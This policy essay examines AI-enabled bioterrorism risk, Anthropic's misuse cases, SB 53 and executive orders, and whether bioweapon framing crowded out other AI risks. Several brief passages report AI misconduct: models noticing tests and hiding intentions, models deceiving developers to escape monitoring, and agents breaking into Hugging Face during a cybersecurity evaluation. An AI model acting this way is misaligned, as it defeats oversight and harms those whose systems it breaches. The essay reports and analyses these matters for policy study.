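By 2026 Nelson herself thought the emphasis had gone too far. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) welcomed AI companies' work on pandemics but wrote that the field was "overly focused" on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", which left threats from states and organized terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

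Hendrycks and colleagues wrote only that non-state actors "may" be the greater risk. They could still be right, but only if AI gets many novices past the hardest steps and enough of them try. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI did not increase the number of novices who finished the work. For now, the history and the model both suggest that people with expertise are the greater risk.

### The scientists who used Claude

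In September 2026, Anthropic gave the public its first detailed look at who has sought a chatbot's help with worrying biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases:

1. A grant application proposed research at a military institute on making chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Claude's filters blocked the requests.
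2. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical.
3. A customer had Claude draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.
4. A researcher with state support built a catalog of venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
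5. A researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

All of the people involved were "working scientists", and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. None of the cases resembles the story of an angry amateur following a chatbot's step-by-step instructions.

The cases don't show that Anthropic caught a state weapons program, either. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, said in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that nobody could tell from them what connection, if any, the research had to such a program. All the pathogens already cause disease somewhere, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them, and the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. Some of the researchers had hidden their locations, perhaps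 to keep weapons work secret, or perhaps just to use the best available tool to help their careers.

Anthropic points out that scientists can work on a weapon without knowing it. The Soviet organization Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a fair reason not to rely on what a user says or even believes. But it also means that innocent behavior can never clear anyone of suspicion, so investigators need other evidence, such as an institution's funding and publications.

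Retellings have already made one case sound worse. Gounder writes that the researcher wanted to alter orthopoxviruses "so they could better dodge immune defenses". According to Anthropic, the researcher planned to find genes that suppress an immune defense and confirm that deleting one weakens the virus in mice. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger, but the application did not propose doing so.

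The five cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic chose them as some of the most notable it had found, and its investigators are more likely to look at people in countries where it does not offer Claude. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search will find scientists who work for states regardless of what amateurs are doing. The cases are therefore good evidence that experts find AI useful for sensitive biology, but they are not evidence that novices aren't trying to use it too.

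Anthropic designed its filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. The filters worked as intended on the influenza and chikungunya research, but the work on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered because it involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programs for users whose identity and institution it has checked.

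### Which remedies follow

| If the main danger is | Remedies to favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI | Chatbot safeguards, DNA synthesis screening, police work | Open-weight models, and suppliers that do not screen |
| Skilled insiders | Vetting staff, guarding pathogen collections, verified access to the best AI models | Insiders have legitimate reasons for most of what they request |
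| State programs | Intelligence, deterrence, inspections | The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system |
| Accidents | Safer laboratories, open reporting, limits on the riskiest experiments | Laboratories that report accidents risk blame and lost funding |

Some of these remedies conflict. Suppose a scientist discovers that a kind of experiment could create a dangerous virus. Publishing a warning makes sense if accidents are the main worry, because other scientists will avoid the experiment, but the warning is an information hazard if the main worry is terrorism. For this reason, the forum post argues that the risks of publishing usually outweigh the benefits.

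Access controls cause a similar disagreement. Montague considers them damaging to research and would rather have intelligence agencies look for the large programs that he thinks a catastrophe would require. That would be sensible if he is right about the hardest step, but otherwise agencies would be looking for large laboratories while the danger came from small ones. The forum post favors DNA screening and better AI safeguards, partly because they seem more achievable than verifying that states comply with a treaty. That is a good reason to start with them, but it isn't evidence that they address most of the danger.

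Governments can do a lot to reduce biological risk without settling the dispute. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends a range of tools to counter biological threats "regardless of source", since pathogens can cause harm without AI. Vaccines and well-staffed hospitals, for example, help in any outbreak. Manheim told Transformer that most of what people should do about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Yet Transformer reported that the Trump administration cut nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025.

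In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) suggests deciding in advance what evidence would justify the measures that do depend on the source. He recalls being asked in 2023 whether to brief the president immediately about two cases of avian influenza in one Cambodian family. His team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the alarm, and there was no sign of that, so he advised waiting.

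He proposes similar triggers for AI. One is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve experimental problems that once required an expert's judgment. Another is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Either would be a good reason to rank novices higher as a threat. But officials can respond to a trigger only if someone is looking for it, and Panjabi wants independent evaluators, rather than the companies, to check each new model before its release.

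## Whether the emphasis on bioterrorism crowded out other AI risks

Evaluators who are looking for signs of biological danger can't spend the same hours looking for bias or deception. Since 2023 critics have complained that warnings about AI catastrophe, with bioterrorism as the lead example, crowd out other risks, meaning that they displace attention, money or law that would have gone elsewhere. The complaint combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

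1. The example displaced present harms, such as discrimination and fraud. Evidence for this would be laws that leave those harms out, people who worry less about them after hearing about a catastrophe, or funders who moved their money.
2. The example displaced loss of control. Evidence would be rules and tests that cover terrorists with chatbots but ignore AI systems that act against their operators' wishes.
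3. The example displaced ordinary biosecurity and public health. Evidence would be money or researchers moving from vaccines and disease surveillance to AI.

All three depend on what would have happened otherwise. A law that puts bioweapons first may have replaced a law about discrimination, or it may have been the only AI law its sponsors could have passed. Most of the evidence also concerns catastrophic risks in general, so it bears only indirectly on bioterrorism.

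### Which risks the rules name

Lawmakers usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN). President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) uses this grouping to define the riskiest AI models. In April 2024, four senators proposed federal oversight of advanced AI (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). California's legislature passed *SB 1047* that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder successor, *California SB 53* (reproduced in the policy database AGORA). The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Chin lists its main risks. AI companies have also written their own frameworks.

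| Rules | Dangers named, in order | Loss of control | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 (definition of the riskiest models) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Yes | Yes, elsewhere in the order |
| Senators' framework, 2024 | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | No | No |
| SB 1047, 2024 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, serious crimes by a model acting on its own | Partly | No |
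| SB 53, 2025 | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Yes | No |
| EU code, 2025 | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Yes | Manipulation; the EU's AI Act deals with discrimination separately |
| OpenAI's first framework, 2023 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Yes | Persuasion |

Weapons come first in most of these lists, but the opening paragraph of Biden's order puts "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" first and national security last. The order has eight guiding principles, including one each on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

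Biology got special treatment in the technical parts of the order. Until the government had written guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests in four areas, and the first was whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. The reporting rules covered most models only if their training took more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Still, the order is poor evidence that biology displaced attention to present harms, since it contained detailed commitments on both.

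The later American texts are narrower. The senators' framework and both California bills leave out discrimination, but their sponsors meant to cover only extreme risks, and other bills could cover the rest. In the six months after the extinction statement, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy technology, election interference and deepfakes. But introducing a bill is easy, and a list of laws cannot show whether one of these stalled because lawmakers were busy with bioweapons.

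### The senators who left out loss of control

The senators' framework is the best evidence for the second claim. Its summary is about "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors" who misuse AI, and does not mention an AI that escapes its operators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on loss of control for two decades, objected in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It asked the senators to broaden the plan, because an AI that people cannot control could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well. But MIRI was also "heartened" by the framework, which it considered one of the first in Congress to take extreme risks seriously.

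One of the four senators, Mitt Romney, had heard Jeff Alstott of RAND testify the previous September about existential risks from AI, especially biosecurity. Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The bioweapons example plausibly shaped the framework. But if nobody had mentioned bioweapons, the senators might have written no framework at all, rather than one about loss of control.

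Elsewhere, biology and loss of control tend to appear together. Biden's order covered models that copy themselves as well as models that help terrorists. One of the four sessions on risks at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023 was devoted to loss of control. Present harms were less prominent there, since they shared the single session on AI's effects on society. The experts who advised California's governor wrote that the evidence had grown for both CBRN and loss-of-control risks, in a passage quoted in a state Senate press release for SB 53.

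California's drafters also dealt with a problem that 1a3orn had raised about the early biology studies. In effect, SB 1047 and SB 53 both require uplift, meaning that the model must help people more than other sources would. An early version of SB 1047 counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. SB 53 excludes information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

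Companies have been more selective. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including biology and persuasion. Its 2025 revision kept biology but dropped persuasion, which OpenAI planned to handle through its usage rules instead. Of the four, persuasion was the closest to a harm that people already experience, so dropping it is a better example of narrowing than anything in the laws. Anthropic borrowed the form of its framework from biology. According to Transformer, its third AI Safety Level is meant to parallel a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory, which handles germs such as tuberculosis.

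### Whether talk of catastrophe makes people forget present harms

The complaint that warnings about future AI catastrophes distract from present harms became common in 2023. That June, *Nature*'s editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how the public assesses risk, quotes that line to dispute it. Neither side had much evidence at the time.

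Two political scientists at the University of Zurich then tested the idea. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. The participants then rated various risks.

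The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read about existential risk also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. People in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

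One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest study, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Even a simple average of the two results is a fall of only about 0.15 points.

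These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias and job losses, but weaker evidence about politics. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high score, whereas a senator with one hour for AI has to choose among them. Participants also answered right after reading the headlines once, so the experiments do not test the effect of hearing the same warning for three years. Hoes and Gilardi studied existential risk in general, which they describe mainly as AI eluding human control, so bioterrorism could have a different effect.

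Hoes says in the University of Zurich announcement that talk of distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones, and the results support about that much. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the results by citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Extinction warnings may not have moved the public enough to crowd out concern about other AI risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organizations that campaign or advise on technology, argue that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilization. They say concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits the polling from early 2026, in which fraud topped Americans' concerns about AI.

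### One funder for two fields

Lawmakers and researchers have less time than the public has worries, and here the critics have a stronger case. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded both AI safety and biosecurity:

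- RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity.
- The Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, had received $5.2 million.
- Georgetown's CSET had received $97 million since 2019.
- Nearly $3 million went to the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Several worked in Senate offices on AI or biosecurity.

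By that October, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until the end of 2023, according to VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*.

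Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that the risks were competing because Congress has so little time for technology that "we get one shot" before it stops paying attention.

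A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time, and that no funder can influence RAND's findings. Horizon's director said the group did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said many of the people it funded did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and rejected the idea that money motivated any of them.

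Even if analysts can discuss two AI risks at once, Congress may not be able to act on both. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who works on AI, gave the critics some support in a second Politico article, Brendan Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Just after an employee of the Future of Life Institute urged him to restrict open models, Lieu said that very few people asked him for rules on bias in facial recognition, and that he thought the groups worried about catastrophe should raise such problems too.

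That shows one side had more lobbyists, but not that it took anything from the other. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy, so money was still available for work on present harms. If Congress did have only one chance to legislate, it did not use it on biology either, because it still has not passed a law on DNA screening.

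The same article has the best testimony for the third claim, about ordinary biosecurity. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy funded. She said her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks" at the expense of other topics, to win more grants. Two other biosecurity researchers saw little evidence that AI would significantly raise the risk, but would not give their names because they feared retaliation from funders.

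The center answered that its work on large-scale threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that it had recently held only one meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy did not fund. Both accounts could be true, because a grant can influence which topics an organization chooses without creating its interest in them. A count of the center's publications by subject before and after 2016 would be better evidence than either account.

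Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, pointed out that people had once dismissed its work on pandemics as speculative, "but as COVID emerged we wished we had done more sooner". He was right that a lack of past catastrophes is no reason to ignore a risk. But his point does not address Connell's complaint, which was about what researchers gave up.

### The biodefense boom after 2001

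Scientists had a similar argument twenty years ago. After September 11 and the anthrax letters, American spending on civilian biodefense rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. In March 2005, 758 microbiologists protested in an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University was the main organizer. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that another 77 scientists on the agency's staff joined the criticism.

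The signatories counted grants before and after 2001. Grants that mentioned the most feared bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell 27 percent, from 627 to 457, and grants for the microbes that scientists use as models for basic research fell 41 percent, from 490 to 289. The signatories said this diverted money from projects that mattered more for public health.

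The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which handled most of NIH's biodefense money, replied in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It mainly argued that this money was new. The administration had decided to give some agency about $1.5 billion a year for biodefense, and without it NIH would have had that much less. NIAID's budget for everything else grew 52 percent, from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005.

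NIAID also found faults in the count. The signatories had compared five years with four years and four months. Adjusting for this shrinks the two declines from 27 to about 16 percent and from 41 to about 32 percent. More seriously, they had looked at only four of the at least 21 review panels that handled such grants. Some of the decline also came from reclassification, because work on anthrax and plague that used to be funded from the general microbiology budget now counted as biodefense.

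NIAID was defending its own budget, but even its figures show a decline in other research grants. Its research project grants outside biodefense peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and were on track to fall to 3,280 in 2005, a drop of about 6 percent, while biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID attributed the drop to rising costs and a flat budget. The microbiologists had some reason to feel crowded out, but the letter greatly overstated how much they had lost.

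New money for one danger doesn't have to come from work on another, and some of it can benefit that work too. Biodefense funds paid for research on tuberculosis and salmonella, which the people who had protested the spending considered important. Scientists' careers and officials' time are harder to expand than budgets, so this precedent is more reassuring about grants for AI and biology than about congressional attention.

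There is little sign that AI has taken money from public health. The Trump administration's deep cuts to the health department in 2025 are a far larger loss than anything in the AI debate, but nothing suggests that AI caused them. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that the government would get "the most bang for our buck" by closing basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefense. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the warnings that the main task is to fix chatbots.

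The bioterrorism example sometimes helped ordinary biosecurity. A CSET explainer gives the DNA screening requirement in Biden's AI order as an example of a safeguard needed with or without AI. But attaching the requirement to an AI order made it vulnerable to the politics of AI. President Trump rescinded the whole order on the day he took office in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. His replacement screening policy did not come until November 2026.

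### What else the rules for biology can do

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that tests for biology could become a framework for dealing with other risks. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, developed a similar idea for the Carnegie Endowment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified protections in place if its model gains a particular dangerous ability. Karnofsky's detailed example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, but a company could make the same kind of promise about hacking or autonomy.

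Some protections against bioterrorism help with other AI risks more than others do. Security that stops a terrorist from stealing a model's weights also makes it harder for a criminal to steal them, or for the model to copy itself elsewhere. A duty to report incidents is useful for any kind of incident. Filters that block questions about viruses don't help with other risks at all. Tests carry over only partly, because a model has no reason to hide its virology knowledge unless it recognizes the test, whereas a tester looking for loss of control has to worry that the model is hiding its intentions. Transformer reports that models increasingly seem to notice when someone is testing them.

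California's SB 53 is the best case for the argument that concern about bioterrorism provided scaffolding for rules on other AI risks. CBRN weapons come first in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the law also makes large developers explain how they secure unreleased weights and manage the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Of the four kinds of incident the law lists, one is loss of control that causes death or injury and another is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. None is specifically about biology. Legislators had both dangers in mind, so the law may show only that they addressed both, not that concern about one led to rules on the other. It still counts against the claim that biology displaced loss of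 control.

The law measures harm on a scale that suits a pandemic. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If AI agents break into another company's computers but hurt nobody and cause less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if a model also used deception to evade the developer's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A company could have a serious warning and no duty under this law to tell the state.

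Tests and legal duties designed around catastrophic risks offer much less to people who worry about discrimination. Testing whether a chatbot can help make a virus does not show whether a hiring program rejects qualified women, and SB 53 does not require anyone to check for that.

### The turn toward cyberattacks and rogue agents

In 2026 the emphasis shifted quickly toward hacking. In April, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directs officials to design a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The head of the National Security Agency will use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with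 other trusted partners.

The order does not mention biology. Its definition would not cover a model that outperformed every virologist but was mediocre at hacking, whereas the equivalent definition in Biden's order listed CBRN weapons first.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that such news had turned the AI companies' rival plans for superintelligence from "thought exercises into an urgent policy fight". By September, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute were citing rogue agents but not bioweapons when they asked the Senate for binding rules.

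Officials and advocates shifted their attention away from bioterrorism within a few months, despite three years of warnings about it. This is the strongest evidence that the emphasis on bioterrorism did not permanently crowd out other AI risks. Attention seems to follow events, and no AI-assisted bioterrorism had occurred. However, the shift cannot show what governments would have done about rogue agents in 2024 if they had heard less about bioterrorism.

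Concern about hacking has not displaced concern about biology either. The company heads' letter on DNA screening came out two days after Trump's order, and the government's new screening policy followed in November. Trump's order omits bioweapons, but to call this crowding out, one would have to show that officials would otherwise have included them. Critics of the bioterrorism example have to show the same for the risks they say it crowded out.

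Trump's order also omits loss of control. Its section on crime directs the attorney general to prosecute "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, which assumes that a person gave the instruction. The government gets early access shortly before a developer shares a model with outside partners, but the July break-in happened during testing. Trump's officials focused on hackers instead of terrorists but still assumed, as the senators had in 2024, that the danger comes from a person with bad intentions. That assumption, more than the focus on biology, may be why both texts leave out loss of control.
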